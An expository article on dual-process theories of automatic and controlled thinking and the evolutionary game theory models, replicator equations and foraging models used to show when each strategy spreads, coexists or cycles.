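# Automatic and controlled decision-making in evolutionary game theory: when quick strategies win, and what AI tools may change

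## Automatic and controlled thinking, and how evolutionary models compare strategies

Dual-process theories in psychology hold that people make decisions in two broad ways. Automatic processing is fast, takes little effort and follows a fixed response. Controlled processing is slower and takes more attention, but it adapts to the situation. Evolutionary game theory, a branch of mathematics, studies how the mix of strategies in a population changes when the more successful ones spread. Since 2015, a small group of researchers has combined the two fields to study what happens when quick and careful deciders compete. In their models, controlled processing often fails to take over the whole population, despite its usefulness. It can lose outright, settle into a stable mix with automatic processing, or rise and fall in cycles.

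### The trade-off between speed and flexibility

The distinction between automatic and controlled thinking is decades older than the evolutionary models that use it. In *Cyclical population dynamics of automatic versus controlled processing*, Rand, Tomlin and colleagues (2017) take it from research on attention by Posner and Snyder (1975) and Schneider and Shiffrin (1977), and from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). They describe automatic processes as hardwired or over-learned, which makes them efficient but hard to adjust to the details of a new case.

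*Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023) gives an example from mental arithmetic. An adult asked for half of $100 knows the answer at once. Most people have to work out 220 × 30 in steps. They multiply 22 by 3 to get 66, then put back the two zeros to get 6,600, holding each partial result in mind as they go. The slow method works for any pair of round numbers, while the quick answer works only for half of $100.

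Rand and colleagues compare automatic and controlled thinking to compiled and interpreted programs. A compiler translates a whole program into machine instructions before it runs, so the program runs fast but has to be recompiled after any change. An interpreter translates each line as the program runs, which is slower but lets the programmer change a line at any time. Similarly, an automatic response comes from adaptation that happened long ago, over a childhood or many generations, while a controlled response adapts to one circumstance at a time.

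The evolutionary models are based on a trade-off between automatic and controlled responses. Automatic responses are fast and take little effort but are rigid, while controlled responses are adaptable but take more effort and use time the agent could have spent on something else.

There is some evidence that automatic thinking is quick but rigid, and that careful thinking is slower but more accurate. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) reanalysed data on action slips, in which people do the usual thing instead of what they meant to do. They found that habitual responses became active regardless of people's goals, and they describe habit memory as quick to activate and resistant to change. In *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, Forst and Glöckner (2026) had 128 people choose 60 times between two stocks, using the forecasts of four experts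 whose past accuracy was shown on the screen. They told one group to decide intuitively and as quickly as possible, and the other to reflect and take its time. The reflective group picked the statistically better stock 91% of the time, against 87% for the intuitive group, but took 9.2 seconds per choice instead of 5.6. Whether the extra accuracy justifies the delay depends on the situation, and in a race for food the delay may matter a lot.

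### The dispute over two types of thinking

Many psychologists doubt that thinking divides into two types. In *The Insidious Number Two*, Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) point out that the usual division bundles together four features of a mental process: whether it is conscious, efficient, intentional, and controllable. This grouping makes sense only if the features go together. Melnikoff and Bargh argue that nobody has shown that they do, and that there are good reasons to think they do not.

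Their best-known example is a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much is the ball? The answer that tends to come to mind first is 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. A forum post, *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*, relays their analysis that this first thought is uncontrollable, because no experimenter has found a way to change it, but also intentional, because it arises only in someone who is trying to solve the puzzle. The same process therefore has features attributed to both automatic and controlled thinking.

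Five defenders of dual-process theory, among them Gordon Pennycook and De Neys, replied that the theory needs only one defining feature. For Evans and Stanovich (2013), that feature is autonomy, meaning that an automatic process runs whenever its trigger appears and uses little working memory, the small store in which people hold and manipulate information. Melnikoff and Bargh answered that a single feature yields no predictions if no other features go along with it. This objection has some force against the evolutionary models, because autonomy alone is not enough for them. They also require low-effort processing to be inflexible.

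De Neys's recent work challenges a different assumption, that people can reach some answers only by deliberating. In the experiments he relies on, people first answer under time pressure, often while memorising something, and then answer again with as much time as they like. Those who end up with the correct answer usually gave it the first time. He also cites Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020), who found that hindering deliberation lowered accuracy on a wide range of classic reasoning tasks from 62% to 52%. Deliberation helps, but people still reach most of the correct answers without it. He attributes this to practice, since responses that once took effort become automatic with repetition, and educated adults have worked with fractions and percentages for years.

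Forst and Glöckner's experiment supports a similar conclusion. They fitted several models of the decision process to each participant's choices, response times and confidence. The most successful was a network in which pieces of evidence and options strengthen or suppress one another until the network reaches a stable state. Versions of this model fitted 59% of participants best, and the proportions did not differ detectably between the quick and slow groups. The experiment shows that a speed-accuracy trade-off can appear without any sign of two separate mechanisms. It does not prove that there is only one, because the experiment changed people's instructions and 5.6 seconds leaves time for some reflection.

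The modellers can accept much of this. Rand and colleagues write that processes lie on a continuum and that their two fixed types are a simplification. *Evolutionary game dynamics of controlled and automatic decision-making* (Toupo, Strogatz and colleagues, 2015) models quick and planning foragers, and describes the contest between wholly automatic and wholly controlled agents as a limiting case. The argument requires only a range of ways of deciding, in which those that take more effort adjust more to the situation. A single mechanism that can use more or less effort would be enough to provide that range.

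This seems an adequate reply to the claim that there are not two types. It is a weaker reply to Melnikoff and Bargh, because a continuum still has only one dimension. If cost and flexibility vary independently, one dimension cannot describe both. An experienced nurse who reads an unfamiliar patient correctly at a glance is both fast and adaptable, a combination the models cannot represent.

Practice is also a difficulty for models with fixed types. If people's deliberate answers become automatic with practice, they can keep benefiting from controlled thinking after the effort has ended, and an automatic agent's payoff should rise with experience. In a model with fixed types, that payoff can rise only if the surroundings change.

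People switch between automatic and controlled thinking, and De Neys argues that the standard theories cannot explain how, since a person would have to deliberate to find out that they needed to deliberate. He proposes that rival intuitions compete, with strengths *I*₁ and *I*₂ between 0 and 1, and that uncertainty is *U* = 1 − |*I*₁ − *I*₂|. Strengths of 0.9 and 0.2 give *U* = 0.3, and the person answers without deliberating. Strengths of 0.6 and 0.5 give *U* = 0.9, which may cross the threshold at which deliberation starts. Deliberation takes effort, and an agent that deliberates only when its intuitions clash makes that effort far less often than one that always deliberates, so it might outcompete both agents that always deliberate and agents that never do.

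Deliberating also doesn't guarantee a better decision. *Defining deliberation for dual-process models of reasoning* distinguishes four functions of deliberation: response control, response generation, response justification and regulation. Someone who spends ten minutes justifying a first hunch has used that time without increasing their payoff.

Researchers disagree about whether it matters if intuition and deliberation differ in kind or in degree. De Neys (2021), in *On Dual- and Single-Process Models of Thinking*, argues that no good evidence settles the question, and that settling it would not help to explain how thinking works. Dewey, in a commentary on that article, replies that an answer would help if psychologists asked whether thinking runs one type of algorithm or two. Dewey's version matters for evolutionary models because selection could tune a single adjustable algorithm towards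 a moderate amount of care in everyone, an outcome that a contest between two fixed types leaves out.

### Fitness and the replicator equation

To compare strategies, the models give each one a fitness: the payoff that determines how fast it spreads. Write *f*_C for the fitness of controlled agents, *f*_A for that of automatic agents, and *x* for the share of the population that is controlled, so that 1 − *x* is automatic. The average fitness is then

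φ = *x* *f*_C + (1 − *x*) *f*_A.

The replicator equation makes the share of controlled agents grow at a rate proportional to how far their fitness exceeds this average: *x*′ = *x*(*f*_C − φ), where *x*′ is the rate of change of *x*. Substituting the average and simplifying gives

*x*′ = *x*(1 − *x*)(*f*_C − *f*_A).

The last factor sets the direction of change. Control spreads when it has a higher payoff than automaticity and shrinks when it has a lower one. Only the difference matters, so a harvest that adds the same amount to everyone's payoff does not affect the spread of control.

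The factor *x*(1 − *x*) sets how fast the mix changes, and imitation is the easiest way to see where it comes from. Suppose people meet in random pairs, and the one doing worse sometimes copies the other, more often when the gap is large. Copying changes the mix only if the two are of different types, which happens with probability 2*x*(1 − *x*). This probability is greatest when the population is evenly split and close to zero when one type is rare. A new strategy therefore spreads slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again as fewer people are left to adopt it.

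At *x* = 0 there are no controlled agents to copy, so the equation leaves the population unchanged. Modellers therefore test for invasion, which means checking whether a few controlled agents added to an automatic population would increase their share. They would if *f*_C exceeds *f*_A when *x* is just above 0. Likewise, automatic agents can invade a controlled population if *f*_A exceeds *f*_C when *x* is just below 1. If the fitness gap only rises, only falls or stays constant as *x* increases, these two tests determine the outcome.

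Suppose a careful decision earns 5 points, minus 1 for the care it takes, for a net payoff of 4, while an automatic decision earns 3. Control has the higher payoff at every value of *x*, so it invades and takes over, which is called dominance. If care took away 3 points instead, the net payoff would be 2, and automaticity would dominate.

Payoffs can also depend on how many others plan. In one case, planners improve the surroundings in ways that mainly help people who do not plan, so an automatic agent earns 3 + 2*x*. In another, automatic agents get in the planners' way, so care lowers a planner's payoff by 3 when no one else plans and by 1 when everyone does. The planner's net payoff is then 2 + 2*x*.

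| Payoff of control | Payoff of automaticity | Gap at *x* = 0.1 | Gap at *x* = 0.9 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | +1 | +1 | Dominance: control takes over |
| 4 | 3 + 2*x* | +0.8 | −0.8 | Coexistence at *x* = 0.5 |
| 2 + 2*x* | 3 | −0.8 | +0.8 | Bistability: the start decides |

When planners help automatic agents, whichever type is rare earns more and multiplies. The population settles at half and half, where the payoffs are equal, and returns there after a disturbance. Toupo and colleagues give the general condition for coexistence as each type doing better while rare, and the condition for bistability as each type doing worse while rare. In the bistable case, a population that starts with 40% planners loses them all, and one that starts with 60% ends up with only planners.

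Neither outcome is necessarily good for the population. In the coexistence example, everyone earns 4 points at the half-and-half mix. With 75% planners the average would rise to 4.125, but automatic agents would earn 4.5 and planners only 4, so the share of planners would fall back. In the bistable example, an all-automatic population stays at 3 points each, although it could earn 4, because the first person to start planning gets only 2.

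None of these examples can produce a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation in the shares of the two types. Each value of *x* fixes the direction of change, so *x* cannot rise through a value and later fall back through it. For the shares to oscillate, the direction of change must also depend on the population's past, as it can when the environment responds slowly. Suppose the planners' improvements take years to arrive. When planners reach half the population, the environment still reflects their earlier, smaller share, so automatic agents still do poorly and the share of planners keeps rising past the balance point. Once the improvements arrive, automatic agents do well, and their share overshoots in turn because the benefits last after many of the planners have gone.

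Delay alone does not produce lasting cycles. With the payoffs in the coexistence example, the swings would shrink and die out. In the simplest model of Rand and colleagues, lasting cycles also require automatic agents to reduce planners' payoffs immediately. This immediate effect, the kind that can produce bistability, pushes the population away from the balance point, and the slower effect that supports coexistence eventually brings it back.

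### Genes or imitation

The equation can describe genetic evolution, where a tendency to deliberate is heritable, fitness means surviving offspring, and *x* changes over generations. As Rand and colleagues note, it describes cultural evolution equally well. In that case, people observe which behaviours succeed and adopt them, and fitness means whatever kind of success others notice and copy.

Only the cultural reading can apply to changes within a lifetime. For example, an office can gain or lose the habit of double-checking its figures in a few months. But this reading requires more of imitators than the equation shows. They must see who is doing well, which is hard when the rewards of planning arrive late. They must also copy the way of deciding, not just the decision. An investor who buys whatever a careful colleague buys, without doing the analysis, has picked up a fixed response and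 counts as an automatic agent.

Whether the model is read as describing biological inheritance or imitation also affects whether cycles are plausible, because they depend on how slowly the environment responds compared with how fast strategies spread. A ten-year lag is short compared with a human generation but very long compared with the time colleagues take to pick up one another's habits.

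## A mathematical model of fast and planning foragers

In 2015, Toupo and colleagues modeled how automatic and controlled agents gather food, keeping the model simple enough to solve with algebra. Danielle Toupo was then a graduate student of the mathematician Steven Strogatz at Cornell. According to Ju (2015), in *Human societies think fast and slow in cycles, mathematicians find*, the project began with David Rand, a psychologist at Yale who wanted to know why people have two ways of thinking. The agents look for food, compete for it and decide when to eat it. Automatic agents grab food more quickly but eat it all at once, while controlled agents are slower but make it last. The paper starts with a constant environment and then covers environments that change with the mix of agents.

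Deciding when to eat is an intertemporal choice, a trade-off between rewards that arrive at different times. People often handle such choices badly. *Time's Influence* (Gülüm Taş, Maknoon and Rezaei, 2026) defines present bias as a tendency to prefer immediate rewards even when later ones are much larger. In *The evolution and devolution of cognitive control*, Tomlin, Rand and colleagues (2015) used intertemporal choice in a computer simulation, partly because a modeller can calculate the best plan exactly and partly because they saw growing evidence that automatic thinking favours immediate rewards.

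### Acquiring food and eating it

Time passes in steps, and every good an agent finds has size 1. The chance of finding a good in a given step is ρ, and β, between 0 and 1, is the advantage that speed gives automatic agents in acquiring it. As before, *x* is the share of controlled agents. The two types acquire a good with probabilities

*p*_A = ρ(1 + β*x*)

*p*_C = ρ(1 − β(1 − *x*)).

Automatic agents benefit from slow rivals, so their bonus grows with *x*, while controlled agents lose goods to fast rivals, so their penalty grows with 1 − *x*. With ρ = 0.2, β = 0.5 and an evenly split population, *p*_A is 0.25 and *p*_C is 0.15, so an automatic agent gets a good every 4 steps on average and a controlled agent every 6.7.

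Subtracting one formula from the other gives *p*_A − *p*_C = ρβ, whatever the mix of fast and slow agents. The average over the whole population, *x* *p*_C + (1 − *x*)*p*_A, is always ρ. Speed therefore redistributes food from slow agents to fast ones without increasing the total, and agents of both types get more food when their rivals are slow.

Food has diminishing returns. An agent that eats an amount *z* in one step gains fitness *z*/(*a* + *z*), where a smaller *a* means returns diminish more steeply. With *a* = 0.15, the value Toupo and colleagues use to illustrate the constant environment, eating a whole good at once (*z* = 1) yields 1/1.15 = 0.87. Eating it over five steps (*z* = 0.2) yields 0.2/0.35 = 0.57 per step and 2.86 in total, more than three times as much fitness from the same food.

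An automatic agent gains 1/(1 + *a*) from each good and waits 1/*p*_A steps on average from one good to the next. Dividing the gain by the wait gives its fitness per step:

*f*_A = *p*_A/(1 + *a*).

A controlled agent spreads each good evenly over its own average wait of 1/*p*_C steps. It therefore eats *p*_C in every step, and its fitness is

*f*_C = *p*_C/(*a* + *p*_C).

The first formula is linear in *p*_A, because an automatic agent that finds twice as much food eats meals of the same size twice as often. The second is concave, so it flattens as *p*_C rises. A controlled agent that finds twice as much food eats portions twice as large, and the second half of a portion is worth less than the first. When the chance of acquiring food goes from 0.1 to 0.2, automatic fitness doubles from 0.09 to 0.17, while controlled fitness rises only from 0.40 to 0.57.

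If speed gave no advantage, controlled agents would always win, since *p*/(*a* + *p*) is greater than *p*/(1 + *a*) for any *p* between 0 and 1. Which type wins therefore depends on whether the slower, controlled agents lose more by getting less food than they gain by using it better.

### The two invasion conditions

Suppose first that everyone is controlled, so *x* = 1. Controlled agents then acquire food with probability ρ, and a lone automatic newcomer acquires it with probability ρ(1 + β). The population resists the newcomer if

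ρ/(*a* + ρ) > ρ(1 + β)/(1 + *a*).

Dividing both sides by ρ and multiplying by 1 + *a* gives (1 + *a*)/(*a* + ρ) > 1 + β. Subtracting 1 from both sides leaves

β < (1 − ρ)/(*a* + ρ).

Now suppose that everyone is automatic, so *x* = 0. They acquire food with probability ρ, while a lone controlled newcomer manages only ρ(1 − β). The population resists if

ρ/(1 + *a*) > ρ(1 − β)/(*a* + ρ(1 − β)).

Dividing by ρ and multiplying out the denominators gives *a* + ρ(1 − β) > (1 − β)(1 + *a*), or *a* > (1 − β)(1 + *a* − ρ). Solving for β gives

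β > (1 − ρ)/(1 + *a* − ρ).

The two limits have the same numerator, so they are equal when *a* + ρ = 1 + *a* − ρ, which means ρ = 1/2. With *a* = 0.15, both are then about 0.77.

When ρ is below 1/2, the limit for the controlled population is the higher one. Values of β between the limits then satisfy both conditions, so each type, once established, can keep the other out. When ρ is above 1/2, the order of the limits reverses, and values of β between them satisfy neither condition, so each type can invade the other.

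The shapes of the fitness formulas explain the reversal. More controlled agents mean more food for everyone. When food is scarce, controlled agents gain more fitness from the extra food because they are on the steep part of their curve, so their relative fitness rises as they become more common. Their curve flattens when food is plentiful, and automatic agents then gain more.

### Four worlds with different outcomes

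The table gives the fitness of both types at the two extremes for four pairs of values, all with *a* = 0.15.

| ρ | β | Almost all automatic: *f*_C against *f*_A | Almost all controlled: *f*_C against *f*_A | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.40 against 0.17 | 0.57 against 0.26 | Control takes over |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 against 0.43 | 0.77 against 0.87 | Automaticity takes over |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.62 against 0.52 | 0.80 against 0.83 | Coexistence at *x* = 5/6 |
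| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.12 against 0.17 | 0.57 against 0.33 | Bistability, threshold near *x* = 0.08 |

With ρ = 0.2 and β = 0.5, food is scarce and speed helps only moderately. A lone planner among automatic agents gets a good every ten steps, while each automatic agent gets one every five. The planner still has more than twice their fitness, because it eats a little in every step, while they eat each good all at once and then go hungry. Planners become more common, and they do even better as automatic agents become rarer.

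With ρ = 0.5 and β = 1, a lone planner among automatic agents never gets any food, so planning cannot help it. Automatic agents can also invade a population of only planners, because the first one acquires a good in every step and earns 0.87 against the planners' 0.77. Automaticity then takes over, and everyone ends up with 0.43. The population acquires exactly as much food as it did when everyone planned but wastes much of it, and speed no longer gives anyone an advantage because no slower rivals are left. As long as *p*_A is at most 1, a population of only planners has a higher average fitness than any other mix, including the mixes that evolution leads to.

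With ρ = 0.6 and β = 0.6, food is more plentiful and neither type can exclude the other. The stable mix is where the two fitnesses are equal. Since *p*_A = *p*_C + 0.36, that means

1.15 *p*_C = (*p*_C + 0.36)(*p*_C + 0.15),

which simplifies to *p*_C² − 0.64 *p*_C + 0.054 = 0. The solutions are *p*_C = 0.54 and *p*_C = 0.10. Because *p*_C = 0.24 + 0.36*x* in this world, 0.54 corresponds to *x* = 5/6, while 0.10 would need a negative share of planners. At five planners to one automatic agent, everyone earns 0.78. If automatic agents become rarer than that, each of them finds so many slow rivals to beat that it gets food in almost every step. If planners become rarer, both types get less food, but planners lose less fitness than automatic agents do, because the planners' curve is fairly flat at this point.

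With ρ = 0.2 and β = 0.9, food is scarce and speed matters a lot. A lone planner waits 50 steps between goods, and rationing does not make up for the wait. The same algebra gives a balance point at *x* ≈ 0.08, but here it is a threshold. Planners die out if they start at 5% of the population and take over completely if they start at 10%. A population of automatic foragers stays at a fitness of 0.17, although a population of planners would reach 0.57 on the same food.

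Toupo and colleagues summarize these outcomes in terms of wealth and competition. Control wins in poor worlds with little competition, and automaticity wins in rich worlds with high competition. Rich worlds with little competition produce coexistence, while poor worlds with high competition produce bistability. This summary is a fair guide but imprecise about coexistence, which also requires a minimum level of competition. At ρ = 0.6, for example, control takes over completely if β is below 0.53.

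### The fifth outcome

There is one more possibility, which the invasion conditions alone do not reveal, because in this model the fitness gap can rise and then fall as planners spread. The gap is

*f*_C − *f*_A = *p*_C/(*a* + *p*_C) − (*p*_C + ρβ)/(1 + *a*).

As *x* goes from 0 to 1, *p*_C rises from ρ(1 − β) to ρ. The gap between the controlled curve and the automatic line grows while the controlled curve is steeper, then shrinks. The controlled curve has slope *a*/(*a* + *p*_C)² and the automatic line has slope 1/(1 + *a*). The gap has a single peak where these slopes are equal, at *p*_C = √(*a*(1 + *a*)) − *a*, or about 0.27 when *a* = 0.15.

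This is why the model has exactly five kinds of outcome. If planners do better at both extremes, the gap cannot fall below zero in between, because it has a single hump, so control takes over. If they do better at only one extreme, the gap crosses zero once, which gives either coexistence or bistability. If they do worse at both extremes, automaticity usually takes over, but the gap may rise above zero in the middle, which gives the fifth outcome.

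At ρ = 0.5 and β = 0.85, the two fitnesses are equal at *x* ≈ 0.18 and again at *x* ≈ 0.82, and planners do better between those points. A population that starts with 10% planners loses them all, while one that starts with 30%, or with almost all planners, settles at 82%. Planners cannot invade a population of fast agents because a few planners among many fast rivals get too little food to survive. A few fast agents can invade a population of planners because the planners leave food that is easy for them to take.

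This possibility disappears when the top of the hump falls below zero, which happens when ρβ exceeds (√(1 + *a*) − √*a*)². For *a* = 0.15, this limit is 0.469. In the world with ρ = 0.5 and β = 1, ρβ is 0.5, just above the limit, so automaticity wins from any starting mix.

Models that treat fitness as linear in the population shares do not produce this outcome, because with two types the fitness gap is then a straight line that crosses zero at most once. Dey, Franci and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback Controlled Bifurcation of Evolutionary Dynamics with Generalized Fitness*, note that researchers have typically assumed linear fitness in a version of the replicator equation that adds mutation.

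### How much depends on diminishing returns

The value of *a* matters as much as the other two parameters. At *a* = 1, spreading a good over five steps yields 0.83 instead of the 0.5 from eating it at once, so planning gains far less than at *a* = 0.15. The limit on ρβ falls from 0.469 to 0.17, and automaticity takes over in three of the four worlds in the table. In the remaining one, with ρ = 0.2 and β = 0.5, planners won from any start at *a* = 0.15, but at *a* = 1 they need about 30% of the population before they can spread. Toupo and colleagues likewise found that raising *a* enlarges the range in which automaticity dominates and drastically shrinks the others.

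To place a real population in one of the five regions, a researcher would need to know how plentiful its food was, how much speed helped in getting it, and how quickly the value of extra food declined. The model does not estimate these quantities. It proves that if agents acquire and use food according to these formulas, certain values of ρ, β and *a* are sufficient for control to win, lose or coexist with automaticity. This refutes the idea that selection must favour planners because they use resources better, but it gives no reason to think that human ancestors lived under any particular set of values.

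Finding both types in a real population would not show that this mechanism had kept them there. Rand and colleagues describe an earlier model by Wolf, van Doorn and Weissing (2008), in which some animals give up some fitness to adjust to a changing environment and others do not adjust. The benefit of the correct action falls as more animals choose it, so the two kinds coexist stably without any race for food.

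### How well the assumptions hold up

If ρ(1 + β*x*) is greater than 1, then *p*_A exceeds 1 and is not a valid probability. With ρ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, for example, a lone automatic agent among planners would acquire a good with probability 1.2. Capping *p*_A at 1 slows the spread of automaticity but never changes which type does better, because an automatic agent that gets a good in every step earns 1/(1 + *a*), and a planner earns less than that whenever *p*_C is below 1.

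The model probably understates the benefits of automatic processing, since the only one it includes is speed in acquiring food. Tomlin and colleagues mention two others, lower energy use and greater reliability. Even a small penalty for thinking could matter. In the coexistence example, with ρ = 0.6 and β = 0.6, a lone planner earns 0.62 per step and its automatic neighbours earn 0.52. Subtracting 0.1 per step from the planner's payoff would stop planners from invading. Rand and colleagues include such a penalty in their later, more general model, partly because they think the foraging models depend on the details of one kind of decision.

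The formula for *f*_C also overstates planners' fitness because it treats food as if it arrived at regular intervals. If an agent has a fixed chance of finding food in each step, the gaps between finds vary. For example, a planner with a 0.2 chance per step that spreads each good over five steps has a 0.8⁵, or 33%, chance of finding nothing in five steps. It therefore goes hungry a third of the time and eats overlapping portions at other times, so its average fitness is 0.43, not 0.57. Irregular finds don't reduce automatic agents' fitness, because each of their meals is worth the same whenever it comes.

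In the coexistence example, the same correction lowers a lone planner's fitness from 0.62 to about 0.47, below its neighbours' 0.52, so control could no longer invade. A planner with a large store could average out its luck and come close to the fitness the formula predicts, but only if the food did not rot or get stolen. Tomlin and colleagues, whose simulated planners did take their stores into account, concede that computing the optimal plan is almost certainly beyond real agents, but add that simple rules of thumb may come close to it.

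The model also simplifies by treating every agent as wholly automatic or wholly controlled. Toupo and colleagues are confident that this did not distort their results, because the earlier simulation, whose agents used both kinds of processing, had produced the same dynamics. The simulation offers some reassurance about agents that switch at random between the two, but it does not cover an agent that grabs food quickly and then thinks about how to eat it.

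Such an agent would acquire food with probability *p*_A and eat it at a planner's pace, so its fitness would be *p*_A/(*a* + *p*_A). This is at least as high as an automatic agent's fitness, and higher than a controlled agent's whenever speed matters. Among automatic agents at ρ = 0.5 and β = 1, its fitness would be 0.77 and theirs 0.43. The model excludes this agent by assumption. An animal that has to decide how much of a carcass to take while rivals are closing in may well lose the carcass if it stops to think. But if it can carry the food off and decide later, there seems to be no reason why quick agents should be wasteful.

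Tomlin and colleagues accept that automatic behaviour could include genetically fixed habits, as a squirrel's saving for winter may be. In some extra simulations, they let the automatic rule draw on stored food and evolve over generations, and control still rose and fell. They attribute this to planners adjusting faster than an inherited rule can when the environment changes. In a constant environment, that advantage should eventually disappear, because evolution has enough time to produce a good saving habit. The constant model therefore relies entirely on the assumption that automatic agents eat everything at once.

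### Whether quick choices are impatient

The evidence for that assumption comes mostly from studies of people choosing between sums of money. In *Separate neural systems value immediate and delayed monetary rewards*, McClure, Laibson and colleagues (2004), including Jonathan Cohen, who later worked on the foraging model, scanned people's brains during such choices. Parts of the limbic system, which is involved in emotion and reward, were more active when one of the rewards was available immediately. Regions of the prefrontal and parietal cortex were active whatever the delay, and their relative activity was greater when people chose the later reward. Economides, Guitart-Masip and colleagues (2015), in *Arbitration between controlled and impulsive choices*, also found separate brain signals for an action's immediate and long-run value.

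Automatic agents have an advantage because they are faster, but separate signals do not show that one kind of choice is faster than the other. In *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015) examined 41 people's choices between $25 now and a larger sum later. People took 1,169 milliseconds on average to choose the immediate money and 1,229 to choose to wait, a difference that could be due to chance. When the analysis included only trials in which the $25 was especially attractive, impatient choices were reliably faster, at 1,152 milliseconds against 1,257. This difference disappeared after accounting for how strongly each person preferred one option. People choose faster when the choice is easy, so an experimenter can make either patience or impatience look intuitive by selecting the right offers.

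A much larger comparison supports the same conclusion. In their conference talk *Response Times in Intertemporal Choice Do Not Support Dual-System Models*, Pongratz and Schoemann analysed 112 datasets with more than 12,000 people and found no support for the predictions of dual-system theories, such as faster choices of the smaller, sooner reward. The response times fitted models in which a person accumulates evidence for each option until one is far enough ahead. They have published 100 of the datasets, covering almost 1.2 million choices, in *A large-scale dataset of choice and response-time data in intertemporal choice* (2026), so other researchers can check the result.

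Hurrying people is a more direct test than measuring their response times. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute latencies causally shape intertemporal decisions*, had 126 students choose between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones. The students chose the later reward 58.9% of the time when they could answer at their own pace, 65.5% with a two-second limit, and 53.9% when they had to wait ten seconds before answering. Time pressure made students who were already patient more patient, and impatient students less patient. Their mouse movements suggest that this happened because hurrying strengthened the influence of whatever they took in first, which for most students was the amounts rather than the delays. A review, *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics*, describes a similar finding by Lindner and Rose, whose participants showed less present bias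 under time pressure.

However, Tomlin and colleagues cite experiments in which interfering with controlled processing pushed people towards options that were immediately gratifying but had lower payoffs. Distraction and time pressure may work differently, since a distracted person can still take time over a choice.

These experiments make it doubtful that thinking quickly makes people impatient in general. They weaken the case for identifying the model's fast, wasteful strategy with automatic thinking and its slow, thrifty strategy with controlled thinking, but the algebra still applies to any contest between two such strategies. The experiments are also quite different from the situation in the model, since a student choosing between 40 yuan next week and 60 yuan next month is not hungry, has no rival for the money, and cannot consume it immediately.

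## How delayed environmental change makes the two types rise and fall

In the constant foraging model, food is equally plentiful however many planners there are. Real planners change their surroundings by digging wells, storing grain and setting up institutions, which also helps people who never plan. Rand and colleagues built a more general model around this feedback. It leaves out foraging and describes the contest between the two types with three quantities, *p*, *c* and *w*. They calculated exactly how slowly the surroundings must respond for control to rise and fall indefinitely.

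### The general feedback model

A controlled decision earns 1 and an automatic decision earns 1 − *p*, so *p* is the payoff advantage of control. (This *p* is unrelated to *p*_A and *p*_C, the chances of acquiring food in the foraging model.) The value of *p* is close to 1 in a harsh, unpredictable world, where fixed responses often go wrong, and close to 0 in a comfortable world, where almost any response works.

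Control has a fixed cost, *c*, for the time and effort it takes. Automatic agents add to this cost, for example by using up resources that planners were counting on. The extra cost is *w* when everyone else is automatic, and it shrinks to zero as automatic agents disappear. The two fitnesses are

*f*_C = 1 − *c* − *w*(1 − *x*)

*f*_A = 1 − *p*,

and the replicator equation becomes

*x*′ = *x*(1 − *x*)(*p* − *c* − *w*(1 − *x*)).

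A second equation describes the surroundings:

*p*′ = ((1 − *x*) − *p*)/τ.

*p* drifts towards the current share of automatic agents. If everyone plans, the world gradually becomes comfortable, and if nobody does, it gradually becomes harsh. The lag τ sets the speed of the drift. With a fixed mix of agents, *p* would cover 63% of the distance to that share in τ units of time. One unit is the time in which a payoff gap of 1 would multiply the ratio of controlled to automatic agents by about 2.7. A gap of 0.1 would take ten units to do the same.

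At a balance point, neither *x* nor *p* changes. For *p* to stay still, it must equal 1 − *x*. For *x* to stay still, the payoffs must be equal, so *p* = *c* + *w*(1 − *x*). Together these conditions give (1 − *x*)(1 − *w*) = *c*, and therefore

*x*\* = (1 − *c* − *w*)/(1 − *w*).

This mix exists only if *c* + *w* is less than 1. If *c* + *w* is greater than 1, planners cannot spread, because a lone planner does worse than its automatic neighbours even in the harshest world. Planners can never take over completely either, because they would make the world so comfortable that *p* fell to 0, and an automatic agent would then earn 1 while each planner earned 1 − *c*.

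Whether the population settles at the balance point depends on two competing effects. Suppose the share of planners rises slightly above *x*\*. There are now fewer automatic agents to get in their way, so planners' payoff rises at once and their share tends to grow further, at a rate of *w* *x*\*(1 − *x*\*) for each unit of displacement. Meanwhile, *p* adjusts to the new mix at a rate of 1/τ. The balance is stable if the adjustment is faster than the growth, so the critical lag is 1/(*w* *x*\*(1 − *x*\*)). Substituting for *x*\* gives

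τ\* = (1 − *w*)²/[*cw*(1 − *c* − *w*)].

If τ is below τ\*, the population settles at *x*\*. Above τ\*, any small disturbance grows into a limit cycle. This change is called a Hopf bifurcation. With *c* = 0.5 and *w* = 0.15, *x*\* is 0.35/0.85, or about 0.41, and τ\* is 0.7225/0.02625, or about 27.5. Rand and colleagues illustrate the model with these values and a lag of 50, which is long enough to produce cycles.

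Cycles arise more easily when *w* is large, as they write, since τ\* can never be less than 4/*w*. Their claim that a small *c* also helps is misleading. For a given *w*, the critical lag τ\* is shortest when *c* = (1 − *w*)/2, which puts the balance point at half and half. With *w* = 0.15, cutting *c* from 0.5 to 0.05 raises τ\* from 27.5 to about 120. When *c* is near zero, few automatic agents remain at the balance point. The mix then changes slowly, as it does whenever one type is rare, so the environment can keep up.

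### One turn of the cycle

Solving the equations numerically with *c* = 0.5, *w* = 0.15 and τ = 50 gives a cycle of about 140 time units. The table shows four points in the cycle.

| Point in the cycle | *x* | *p* | Payoff of control | Payoff of automaticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control at its lowest | 0.005 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Control rising through half | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Control at its highest | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
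| Control falling through half | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.66 |

The cycle begins with a few planners in a harsh environment that is still getting harsher. Automatic agents do badly there, so planners spread, going from 10% to 90% of the population in a little over 20 units of time. This is less than half the lag, so the environment cannot adjust in time. When planners reach half the population, *p* is still 0.79, whereas it would be 0.5 if the environment responded instantly. Planners then earn twice as much as automatic agents, so their share keeps rising well past the balance point of 41%.

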